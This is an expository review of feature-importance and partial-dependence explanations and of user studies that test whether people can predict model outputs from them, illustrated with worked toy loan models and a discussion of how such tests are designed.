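# Can people use feature-importance and partial-dependence explanations to predict what a model will do? Evidence from controlled user studies

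## Feature importance, partial dependence and predicting a model

A predictive model for tabular data is a rule that turns one row of a table into an estimate. Each row stands for a case, such as a loan applicant, a hospital patient or a day at a bicycle-rental firm, and each column holds a feature, which is an input variable such as age, income or temperature. A training algorithm builds the rule by adjusting it until its estimates come close to the known outcomes of past rows, such as whether an applicant repaid a loan. The model can then estimate the outcome for a new row. Some models are simple enough to write on one line. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, and neural networks involve far more steps than a person can follow.

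Feature-importance scores and partial-dependence plots are two common ways to describe a model that nobody can read directly. An importance score measures how much the model relies on a feature. A partial-dependence plot (PDP) shows how the model's average output changes as one feature varies. Researchers call such summaries explanations, and some have run controlled studies to test whether people who see them can predict what a model will do.

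Predicting a model's output is useful to people who cannot run the model or cannot test every case. A loan applicant usually cannot run the lender's model, and a developer who can run it still has to choose which cases to try. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that for a complex task nobody can list every scenario in which the system may fail. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and more of them had in fact survived. If a hospital had used the model for triage, patients with asthma would have received less care. A doctor who could anticipate the model's output would have had a reason to prevent this.

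Other people want to know how a prediction will change when a case changes. Lipton notes that borrowers improve their credit ratings by requesting higher credit limits without spending more, which lowers their debt ratio, so they are acting on a belief about how the score will respond. Developers also want to know how predictions respond to changes, and *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents software that lets them edit one case and see the effect. Its running example compares two models that estimate from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and examines one person on whom the models disagree.

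### A loan model with two inputs

A toy model, small enough to work through by hand, makes it easier to see what each kind of explanation contains. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 0.3 + 0.4 × income − 0.2 × debt

Income is 1 for high earners and debt is 1 for people with large debts; both are otherwise 0. All four combinations are equally common, and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.5 or more. To measure errors we also need outcomes, so suppose there are 400 past borrowers, 100 with each combination, and the share of each group who repaid equals its score.

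| Income | Debt | Score | Decision | Repaid, out of 100 | Decisions that match the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | reject | 30 | 70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | reject | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | approve | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | approve | 50 | 50 |

The average score is 0.4. Large debts lower an applicant's score by 0.2 but never change the decision. High earners get the loan whether they score 0.7 without large debts or 0.5 with them, and everyone else is refused at either 0.3 or 0.1.

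### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures a model's reliance on a feature by spoiling that feature and watching performance fall. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for a widely used Python library, sets out the steps. Compute the model's performance s on a table with known outcomes. Shuffle one column, so that each case receives the value of a randomly chosen case, and compute the performance again. Repeat the shuffle k times and subtract the average result from s:

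importance = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

Leo Breiman used this idea for random forests in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended it to any model under the name "model reliance". They divide the expected loss with the feature scrambled by the expected loss with it intact, whereas scikit-learn subtracts. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. Both measures describe one particular model. The paper's larger point is that another model with almost the same accuracy may rely on quite different features.

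In the loan model, feature importance depends heavily on the measure of performance. The model's decisions match the outcome for 280 of the 400 borrowers, an accuracy of 70%. Shuffling income makes the decisions no better than coin flips, so accuracy falls on average to 50% and income has an importance of 0.20. Shuffling debt changes the scores but moves none of them across the 0.5 threshold, so accuracy stays at 70% and debt has an importance of zero.

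Importance can also be measured using the squared error between the score and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for not). This error averages 0.19 on the intact table, 0.27 after shuffling income and 0.21 after shuffling debt. By this measure, debt's importance is 0.02, a quarter of income's 0.08. Model reliance, the ratio of shuffled to intact error, is about 1.11 for debt and 1.42 for income. Whether debt matters to this model therefore depends on whether the question is about its decisions or its scores.

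The choice of performance measure can also change which features appear important in real data. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model of diabetes has four features whose importance clearly exceeds the noise from shuffling when the measure is R², the share of variation in the outcome that the model accounts for. When the measure is mean absolute percentage error, the importance of one of the four, the patient's sex, no longer clearly exceeds that noise.

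### Local attribution with SHAP and LIME

Permutation importance is global because it covers a whole dataset. A local feature attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to one prediction. SHAP and LIME are well-known methods for computing these scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which divides the gap between the average output and the output for this case among the features. The calculation starts from the average, reveals the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. Because the order can affect the result, SHAP averages over all orders. With M features, the contribution of feature i is

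φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S have known values. The contributions add up exactly to the gap. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the mean. Half the loan applicants are high earners, so a high income contributes 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.2 and a low one −0.2. Large debts contribute −0.1 and their absence +0.1. For the high earner with large debts, 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 gives the score of 0.5.

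LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model in the neighbourhood of one case. It creates many altered copies of the case by switching parts of it off at random, runs the original model on each copy, and gives close copies more weight than distant ones. It then looks for a linear model g, with only a few features, that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

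where f is the original model, z is an altered copy and π(z) is its closeness to the case. The weights of g are the explanation. In their illustration, a model has diagnosed flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The authors promise accuracy only near the case in question: a feature that matters there may not matter overall, and the reverse.

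For the high earner with large debts, LIME's fit would recover the lender's weights, 0.4 and −0.2. Debt therefore gets −0.2 from LIME and −0.1 from SHAP, for the same person and the same model. SHAP compares this applicant with the average applicant, whose value for large debts is one half, while LIME compares the applicant with a copy who has no large debts. A reader who took SHAP's −0.1 to mean that clearing the debts would add 0.1 would expect a new score of 0.6, but the formula gives 0.7. The weights also depend on which output the method explains. Ribeiro and colleagues allow f to be either a probability or a yes-or-no answer, and if f is the lender's decision instead of the score, debt's weight in g drops to zero.

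### Ceteris paribus curves and partial-dependence plots

None of these numbers shows the shape of the relationship between a feature and the model's output. In *pdp*, a paper on software for drawing PDPs, Greenwell (2017) writes that ranking the variables is "only part of the story", because an analyst who knows a feature is important will next want to know how the output varies with it.

The simplest chart of that kind is the ceteris paribus curve ("other things held constant"), which follows a single case. Change one feature of the case, keep all the others fixed, and record the model's output at each value:

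CP(v) = f(this case, with the chosen feature set to v)

*Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a textbook chapter, applies this to a 47-year-old man travelling first class on the Titanic. A random forest gives him a survival probability of 0.246. Changing only his class to second lowers the output to 0.054, and changing it to deck crew raises it to 0.454. These results describe the random forest and do not establish what would have happened to the man. The chapter separates exploring a model from making causal claims about the world. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) named such curves individual conditional expectations, a term still used alongside ceteris-paribus profiles. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, describes one as a collection of the other.

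A PDP is the average of these curves over all the cases in a dataset, a construction that Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. Greenwell's recipe is to copy the data, overwrite the chosen column with a single value, run the model on every row, average the outputs, and repeat for the next value. For n rows,

PDP(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(row i, with the chosen feature set to v)

*Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals as an example. To calculate the partial dependence for summer, the analyst changes the season of every day in the table to summer, even for days in January, and averages the model's predictions. The average predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20 degrees Celsius, then level off and dip slightly near 30.

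In the loan example, each feature has only two values, so each curve has only two points. As income goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.7 for applicants without large debts and from 0.1 to 0.5 for applicants with them. The PDP for income is the average of these two curves and rises from 0.2 to 0.6. As debt goes from 0 to 1, the score falls from 0.7 to 0.5 for high earners and from 0.3 to 0.1 for everyone else, so the PDP for debt falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The individual curves for each feature are parallel. *Partial-dependence Profiles*, from the same textbook as the Titanic example, gives this as a general property of additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature. In other models, the curves may run in different directions, and the average can then hide what happens to individual cases.

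Even in this simple model, the averages can mislead someone who wants to predict decisions. Changing an applicant's debt never changes the decision, because one individual curve stays at or above the loan threshold and the other stays below it. But the PDP for debt falls from 0.5, which is enough for a loan, to 0.3, which is not, so a reader could wrongly conclude that large debts lead to refusals. The PDP for income also crosses the threshold, and a reader who concludes that income can change the decision would be right.

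### Four questions about one model

With the numbers in hand, four questions come apart that people easily run together when they speak of understanding a model.

Permutation importance shows which features matter. Income ranks first on both measures, while debt ranks second on one and does not rank on the other. The scores have no sign, so a person who knew only that income has an importance of 0.20 could not tell whether the lender prefers high or low earners.

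Both a PDP and the sign of a SHAP value show whether a feature pushes the output up or down. For example, they can show that income raises a score and debt lowers it.

Knowing the direction of each feature's effect is not enough to predict the model's decision for a given case. For the high earner with large debts, the two features push the score in opposite directions, so a reader also needs the size of each effect, a starting point and the cut-off. Someone with both PDPs can add the two values for this applicant, subtract the average score (0.6 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.5) and compare the result with the lender's cut-off. This works because the model is additive, but the reader must know the average score and the cut-off, and a PDP does not have to display either.

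PDPs, ceteris paribus curves and SHAP values do not show whether a decision is right, because they are computed from the model's outputs alone. Suppose the economy worsens and only 20 of the next 100 high earners with large debts repay, instead of 50. The share of wrong decisions in this group rises from 50% to 80%, but if the lender's formula and the mix of applicants stay the same, so do all of these explanations. Permutation importance does use the true outcomes, but only in an average over the whole table. Debt changes no decision in this example, yet it separates the safer approvals from the riskier ones. In the original table, 30% of approvals go wrong for high earners without large debts and 50% for those with them. A person looking for the model's mistakes should therefore pay attention to debt, even though a person predicting its decisions can ignore it.

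### Simulatability

Success at predicting a model is usually called simulatability, but the word's meaning has shifted. Lipton used it for a property of the model itself. He called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan formula easily qualifies. He doubted that every model in a given family would, however, because a linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Some authors still use the word in this sense. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as simulatable if a human can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. It classes additive models as decomposable instead, since people can study each feature's curve separately even when the full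 calculation is long.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two experiments to test the idea. Participants need only an explanation of the model, not the model itself. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and must give the model's output "regardless of the true output", so correctly predicting a wrong answer counts as a success. In counterfactual simulation, they see an explanation, an input and the output, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output chosen by the experimenter.

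Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the counterfactual test by editing the case themselves and asking participants to predict the model's new output. This is easier to run at scale than collecting participants' own edits, and it has since become a common form of the test.

By 2026, researchers were using "simulatability" in its experimental sense well beyond tabular data. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well someone given explanations can predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses what-if questions to test explanations of language models, including feature attributions written as sentences. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests forward simulation with human participants and with language models acting as judges.

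In the lender example, a forward simulation question would ask participants to predict the decision on the high earner with large debts. The model approves the loan, but a participant who looked only at the PDP for debt, which is 0.3 for this applicant, might predict rejection. A what-if question would tell participants that this applicant scored 0.5 and got the loan, then ask what would happen if the debts were gone. The score would rise to 0.7 and the decision would stay the same. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's original wording, participants would have to name a change that leads to rejection, and the only correct answer is a lower income. However, a participant who had seen no explanation and simply assumed that lenders favour high earners would also get all four of the model's decisions right, giving the same answers as someone who had read every chart correctly.

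## How the tests are built and what a score measures

Few papers on explanation methods test the explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts refer to explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 of them also contained a phrase suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. The team read those 253 and found that 128 (0.7% of the 18,254) reported a human study.

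The true share is probably higher. The search terms paired "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "test" and "evaluation" but left out "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated with users. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise their own figure only to 7%. Some of the 128 studies are also weak evidence. Thirteen do not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

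In more informative studies, participants answer questions about the model that have right and wrong answers. Even then, how informative a right answer is depends on the question, what participants could see when answering, and what they would have said without an explanation.

### Five kinds of question

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 studies that measured people's understanding quantitatively. They sorted the measures by the knowledge they require. The items below use the lender's formula, score = 0.3 + 0.4 × income − 0.2 × debt, with approval at 0.5, to illustrate the question types that matter for feature importance and partial dependence.

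| Question type | Sample item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global importance | Which feature do the lender's decisions depend on more? | Income |
| Partial dependence | How does the average score change when debt goes from 0 to 1? | It falls by 0.2 |
| Misclassification | The lender approves all high earners. Among which of them is approval more often a mistake? | Those with large debts |
| What-if | A high earner with large debts got the loan. What would the decision be if the income were low? | Rejection |
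| Forward simulation | What will the lender decide for a high earner without large debts? | Approval |

The importance question tests whether participants know how heavily the model relies on one feature compared with another. With two features, random guessing is right half the time, and most people would probably pick income anyway because lenders usually care about it. Guessing correctly is harder with a longer list. Wang and Yin, for example, had participants choose the most and least influential features from a list.

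To answer the partial-dependence question, a participant needs both the direction and the size of the change. They can guess the direction from everyday knowledge, since debts rarely help a loan application, but not the 0.2. A test of direction alone is therefore much easier to pass without looking at the chart.

Misclassification questions require participants to compare the model's outputs with what actually happens. A participant who knows that people with large debts default more often would answer the sample item correctly without knowing anything about the formula. When the questions are about single cases and the model is right 85% of the time, a participant can score 85% with even less effort by calling every output correct.

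To answer a what-if question properly, a person has to know how the change affects the model's output for that case and where the cut-off lies. The loan table allows eight questions that change one feature of one type of applicant. All four changes to income flip the decision and the four changes to debt do not, so someone who always answers "no change" gets half of them right. On a test that changed only debt, that person would get every question right.

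Forward simulation is meant to test whether a participant knows how the model combines the features of a new case. But developers train models to be accurate, so a participant who can tell which loan applicants will repay will often match the model's predictions without knowing how it works.

A study may label a task differently than this report does. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) calls one of its tasks forward simulatability. In that task, the judge sees the model's prediction of a household's weekly electricity use and estimates how far off it is. This report classifies that as a question about the model's mistakes.

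### Looking up an answer or predicting it

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a case using an explanation of that same case. Hase and Bansal point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that many explanation methods make this trivial. For instance, a LIME explanation comes with a predicted probability that nearly reveals the output. SHAP has the same problem because its contributions and the average output add up to the output for the case.

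That makes it a look-up question, which the participant can answer by reading or calculating from the tool on the screen. Such questions are worth asking because people need to be able to read a chart before they can use it for anything else. But a correct answer is weak evidence that the person could predict the model's output for a case that comes without a chart.

To deal with the leak, Hase and Bansal explained 16 cases and then tested participants on different cases, without letting them look back at the explanations. Some participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. A low score on this design can therefore mean that people learned nothing from the explanations, or that they learned something and forgot it a few minutes later.

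In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) also took the explanations away, but they gave one test case after every two training cases so that participants had less to remember. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and the explanations were highlighted words.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, left the explanation on the screen and hid only the output. Each of their 200 participants saw curves with a coloured band over the stretch that a simulated AI had supposedly relied on, and predicted whether it would answer Class A or Class B. The band did not show whether the curve had a peak there (Class A) or a valley (Class B), so participants still had to work out the rule. This design puts less strain on memory, but a good score does not show that the person could predict the output without the band.

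The distinction is less clear for global importance scores and PDPs, because the same charts describe the whole model and can stay visible for every test case. If the model is additive, like the lender's, participants may be able to calculate each decision from the PDPs, which makes the test a look-up again. If features interact, participants have to predict the decision, possibly with too little information from the charts to do so.

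### Correcting a score for guessing

Suppose a participant knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, and that each guess is right with probability "chance". Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × chance

and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Someone who knows 40% of the answers on a yes-or-no test and guesses the rest will score 70% on average. On a test with four equally likely options per question, they would need to know 60% of the answers to get the same score. Raw percentages from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable.

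The right baseline also depends on the mix of answers. If a model rejects 90% of the applicants in a test, a participant who always predicts rejection scores 90%. A participant who scores 92% has achieved only a fifth of the possible improvement over that baseline (2 of 10 percentage points).

An average score can also hide large differences between participants. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw fully correct explanations predicted 69% of the outputs on average, where chance was 50%, so the formula gives 38%. The 51 participants' scores clustered near the top and near chance, so the 38% does not describe how much each of them knew. Of the 51, 23 got at least 16 out of 20. Someone guessing by coin toss would do that well about six times in a thousand, so nearly all of these 23 must have learned something. Many of the others had apparently learned nothing.

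### Matching the model without knowing it

The guessing formula assumes that people who do not know the model's output guess at random. They can usually do better by giving what they think the true answer is.

Take a yes-or-no model that is right 85% of the time, and a person who has never encountered the model but independently knows the true answer 80% of the time. The person's answers match the model's when both are right and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer:

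0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71

So the person matches the model's output in 71% of cases without knowing anything about the model. Correcting for guessing does not solve this problem, because the corrected score is still 42%, well above zero.

The remedy is to balance the test, with as many cases that the model gets wrong as cases that it gets right. For the same person the calculation becomes

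0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50

which is no better than a coin toss. Hase and Bansal went one step further and used equal numbers of correct yeses, correct noes, wrong yeses and wrong noes. The model then gives each answer half of the time, so a participant gains nothing by repeating one answer either. For their what-if questions they chose the changes so that the output stayed the same in half of the cases.

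On a balanced test, a person who ignores the model and just answers the question scores 50% only if their mistakes are independent of the model's. People and models often find the same cases hard. Suppose the person is right on 86% of the cases that the model gets right but on only 46% of those that it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is still 80%, but on the balanced test they match the model in 0.50 × 0.86 + 0.50 × 0.54 = 70% of cases, simply by making the same mistakes. Something like this may have happened in Hase and Bansal's study, where participants matched a model of people's incomes in about 71% of balanced cases before they saw any explanations. They had already seen examples of the model's outputs, so some of that figure may reflect real learning about the model.

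A balanced test also has a drawback. The model errs in half of the cases, which no usable model does, so the score does not estimate how often a person would predict the model correctly in ordinary use. Participants also have to know about the balancing, or they will reasonably assume that the model is mostly right. Hase and Bansal used a screening test to check that participants knew.

### Knowledge of the task, the model and its errors

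To describe what a person knows, Chen and colleagues distinguish the true answer for a case x, f(x), from the model's answer, g(x). They define the model's error, z(x), as 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. A person can have a good or poor idea of each. The imaginary participant above knew a lot about f and nothing about g.

How well people know the correct answer varies with the task. When the task is sorting news stories by topic, human judgement defines the correct answer, so a person can tell at once whether the model's output is wrong. A judge cannot check a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend in this way, because the outcome is not yet known.

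SHAP and LIME calculate their scores from the model g alone. If the model's output is hidden, these scores can help a person guess it more accurately, even if the person knows nothing about the subject. Chen and colleagues prove that once the output is visible, an explanation derived only from g cannot improve the person's knowledge of the true answer or of the model's error beyond what the output already provides, unless the person contributes some intuition about the task. The proof assumes that the output is the best answer the model can give, so it already reflects everything in the model that bears on the truth. A person without intuitions can therefore do no better than follow the output.

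They illustrate this with an alien who cannot read any human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with sport, and use this to predict further outputs. But the alien cannot tell whether the connection makes sense, so the highlight does not help it spot the model's errors.

Unlike the alien, human readers have expectations about which features should matter (relevance) and how they should affect the answer (mechanism). A reader who sees that a model relied on race to predict reoffending may suspect an error. An explanation can also teach people something new. One model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review, which few people would have expected. This is possibly because people inventing a stay tend to name the city instead of the street or neighbourhood,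 and a reader who works this out has learned something about fake reviews as well as about the model.

The theorems describe what a perfectly rational reader could extract, so they do not predict how well real participants will do. They also cover only explanations derived from the model alone, which excludes permutation importance. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about true outcomes to explanations, for example by reporting how accurate the model is when "Chicago" is an important word. The main consequence for test design is that misclassification questions partly measure what participants already knew about the subject. Forward simulation and what-if questions can avoid this if the experimenter keeps that knowledge out of the test.

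Chen and colleagues tried to measure and remove participants' prior knowledge of the features in an experiment with 242 people. Participants saw a person's age and education, a model's prediction, and a highlight on the feature the prediction was supposedly based on, and decided whether the person earned more or less than $50,000 a year. The 136 people in the regular group first answered a pretest about which of the two features they thought matters more for income and whether each goes with higher pay. The other 106 skipped the pretest and saw the same features labeled "feature A" and "feature B".

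People who saw letters instead of feature names agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% in the regular group. Four of the eight predictions were designed to contradict the intuition that education matters more than age and that both raise income, so people who trust that intuition should agree roughly half the time. People who saw only letters had little reason to disagree with any of the predictions.

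Comparing responses among the 70 people whose pretest answers showed the expected intuitions better isolates the effect of the explanation. They saw plausible predictions, such as a high income for a 25-year-old with a master's degree, with either education or age highlighted. They agreed with 90.71% of these predictions when education was highlighted and 83.57% when age was highlighted, which implied that youth was the reason for the high income. Since the predictions were the same, the seven-point gap comes from the explanation conflicting with what people believed. The explanations were invented, and the experiment measured agreement instead of accuracy, so it shows that intuition affects how people use a feature-importance explanation, but not that intuition makes them better at finding errors.

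Other researchers choose tasks where prior knowledge helps little or not at all. Arora and colleagues picked fake reviews because people classify them correctly only about 60% of the time, while both models in the study were close to 90% accurate. Baer and colleagues generated random curves that participants could not know anything about. All these methods give a cleaner measure of what participants learned from the explanation. They are less informative about doctors or loan officers, who will combine the chart with their knowledge of the subject, which may improve or worsen their predictions.

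### Baselines, comprehension checks and placebos

Because participants can score well for many reasons, most researchers compare them with people who see no explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal tested the same people twice. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and took a test, then studied the same examples with explanations added and took the same test again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, which seems slightly too strong. A second look at the examples could help by itself, and no group repeated the procedure without explanations. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning a separate group to see no explanations.

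Some results are hard to interpret without a comparison group that sees no explanation. Every participant in Baer and colleagues' experiment saw an explanation, and for some groups the explanation was a band deliberately misplaced on the curve. When those groups scored close to chance, the researchers could not tell whether the misplaced bands contained no useful information or drew attention away from the part of the curve that mattered.

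A participant who misreads the instructions will fail even with a perfect explanation, so some studies use comprehension checks to screen such people out. Baer and colleagues removed anyone who failed their check twice, and they did this before assigning people to groups. This way, the screening could not remove more people from one group than another. Hase and Bansal's screening test also covered each participant's assigned explanation method, so a confusing method could have lost more of its weaker participants than a clear one. However, they removed only two people.

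A no-explanation baseline cannot show whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. In a 1970s experiment by Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even when the reason gave no information. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports that most studies use a no-explanation condition, and describes a proposal to use uninformative "placebic" explanations instead. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) calls the no-explanation control flawed, arguing that almost any explanation that is not obviously false will raise satisfaction.

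*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared informative explanations with two controls, no explanations and placebos that added no new information. Its 189 participants practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits in one of these three conditions, then took a test without help. Participants rated the placebos as just as satisfying as the informative explanations, but the placebos did not improve test scores. The study had no trained model to predict, so its results are more relevant to how explanations are tested than to feature importance.

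The result for the informative explanations depended on the control group. People who received them made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but the difference from the group without explanations did not reach the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). They also earned larger accuracy bonuses than both groups, based on the same answers.

A simple placebo for a feature-importance explanation is the explanation of a different case, which looks right but has the wrong content. Lukassen and colleagues used this placebo to test written summaries of SHAP values. The summaries did not make answers more accurate on any of five tasks, but they raised confidence, and the placebo showed that the presence of text was enough to raise it. The study used language models as judges in place of human readers, so the finding still needs to be tested with people.

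### Prediction as one ability among several

Even a well-controlled score does not show whether predicting a model amounts to understanding it. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, grouped into six clusters: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to change them, explaining them, and designing such a system. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) builds on this account and counts a person as understanding something if they have at least one of the relevant abilities.

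The question types fit this scheme fairly well. Forward simulation and what-if questions test prediction, and misclassification questions test assessment. A person who can say which features matter and in which direction has part of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the counterfactual test belongs under intervening, because participants must reason backwards from the chosen output.

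Speith and colleagues argue that abilities are the most useful thing to measure when testing understanding, even though they may not capture the whole concept. Participants can repeat an explanation they have not grasped or guess a yes-or-no output, but Speith and colleagues do not count this as explaining or predicting. They say a careful test can tell the difference by requiring explanations in the participant's own words or predictions about a range of altered cases. They also want to rule out self-reports, which cannot separate understanding from the feeling of it. A person may still understand a system but lack the words or the means to show it.

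Predicting is only one of the six clusters. By their own account, a person can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing how it turns one into the other. Baer and colleagues found signs of this. Of the 23 people who were shown fully correct explanations and predicted at least 80% of the outputs, only 12 could name the rule afterwards. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. In the group shown slightly misplaced bands, 17 people named the rule, but only 8 of them predicted at least 80% of the outputs. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because a rule about abstract curves is hard to put into words and the researchers had to classify short written answers.

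A prediction test can also miss learning that shows up in a different task. Arora and colleagues had participants predict how a linear model would classify a review and then edit the review to make the model less confident. People who had seen the model's word weights during training predicted 54.5% of the classifications correctly, hardly more than the 53.1% for those who had not. But when they edited reviews with the weights hidden, they lowered the model's confidence by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the others. The researchers suggest that people may learn a few links between words and classifications, enough to push the output in the intended direction, without knowing how all the words in a review combine to produce it.

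## What the explanations reveal in principle

If a reader who never misreads or forgets anything could not predict a model's output from an explanation alone, a participant who does predict it must be using something else, such as examples of the model's outputs or knowledge of the subject. The additive loan model's PDPs, together with the average score and the cut-off, were enough to calculate every decision, but PDPs do not always provide enough information to do this for other models.

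### An interaction that averages out

Suppose another lender scores applicants 0.9 when their income and debt match (both 0 or both 1) and 0.1 when they differ, and approves applicants who score 0.5 or more. The four types of applicant are again equally common.

The partial-dependence plot (PDP) for income shows the average score when every applicant's income is set to the same value. When income is set to 1, half the applicants have matching income and debt and score 0.9, and the other half score 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Setting income to 0 gives the same average, as does setting debt to either value. Both PDPs are therefore flat at 0.5, as they would be for a lender who gave every applicant 0.5.

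Importance scores show that income and debt both matter, but a reader cannot use them to tell which applicants get the loan. Shuffling income leaves half the applicants with the value they already had and changes the score by 0.8 for the other half, an average change of 0.4. Shuffling debt has the same effect.

Flat PDPs and high importance together mean that each feature's effects must cancel out, and the 0.4 determines the size of those effects. Only two models fit: this one and its mirror image, which gives 0.9 to applicants whose income and debt differ. The two models disagree about every applicant, so the reader still can't predict any single case better than chance. Seeing one real decision would show which model is right, and therefore what it does for all four types of applicant. Without the explanations, that decision would reveal the model's output for only one type.

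Ceteris paribus curves would show the interaction directly. As income goes from 0 to 1, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for applicants without large debts and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for those with them. SHAP gives each feature +0.2 when the two match and −0.2 when they differ, so a high income gets +0.2 for an applicant with large debts and −0.2 for one without. These values add up to the score when combined with the average of 0.5, but only for the applicant they explain.

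### Features that move together

Computing a PDP for a feature replaces that feature's value in every row, which can create cases that never occur. If half of the matching lender's applicants instead have high incomes and large debts and the other half have neither, every real applicant scores 0.9. The PDP for income is still flat at 0.5, because half the rows used to compute it combine a high income with no large debts or a low income with large ones. A reader who trusts the chart will therefore predict the wrong score for every applicant.

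SHAP can have the same problem, because its usual form also mixes one case's values with those of other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study an extreme example in which two features are always equal, so all the data lie on a diagonal line. They prove that, for a simple class of models that are constant within each cell of a grid, any pattern of predictions on real cases is compatible with the same SHAP values. This is because the model can be changed away from the line to produce those values without affecting its predictions on real cases.

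In less extreme data, the distortion depends on how the model behaves where it has no data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, generated data with eight features, each pair correlated at 0.85, and tried to reproduce each model's outputs by adding up its PDPs. The R², where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.9 for two models built from decision trees, but only 0.54 for a neural network and 0.62 for a support vector machine, another smooth model. The likely reason, which they did not test, is that tree models cannot give outputs beyond the range they learned, while smooth models can give outputs far outside it on impossible cases. At a correlation of 0.3 the distortion was minor, since giving each curve its best-fitting weight improved R² by only 1% to 2%.

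### How much of a model its charts reproduce

Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, proposed a way to measure how closely a single PDP matches a model. For each case, take the height of the curve as a prediction of the output, and compare its squared error with that of always predicting the average:

match = 1 − (mean squared gap between output and PDP) / (mean squared gap between output and average output)

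For the additive lender, the PDP for income scores 0.8 and the one for debt 0.2. For the matching lender, both score zero.

Szepannek trained a random forest on simulated data in which the outcome was 5 times one feature plus 3 times another, plus noise. The first feature's PDP scored 0.786 and the second's scored 0.356. A second forest predicted Boston house prices from 15 features. Its best PDP, for the share of lower-status residents, scored 0.512. The PDP for the number of rooms scored 0.410, and none of the other 13 reached 0.09. A chart of the best two features together scored 0.759. Using six features at once raised this to 0.931, but nobody can draw a PDP with six features. An analyst would have to combine several charts mentally, and Szepannek knew of no research on how far people can do this with more than two.

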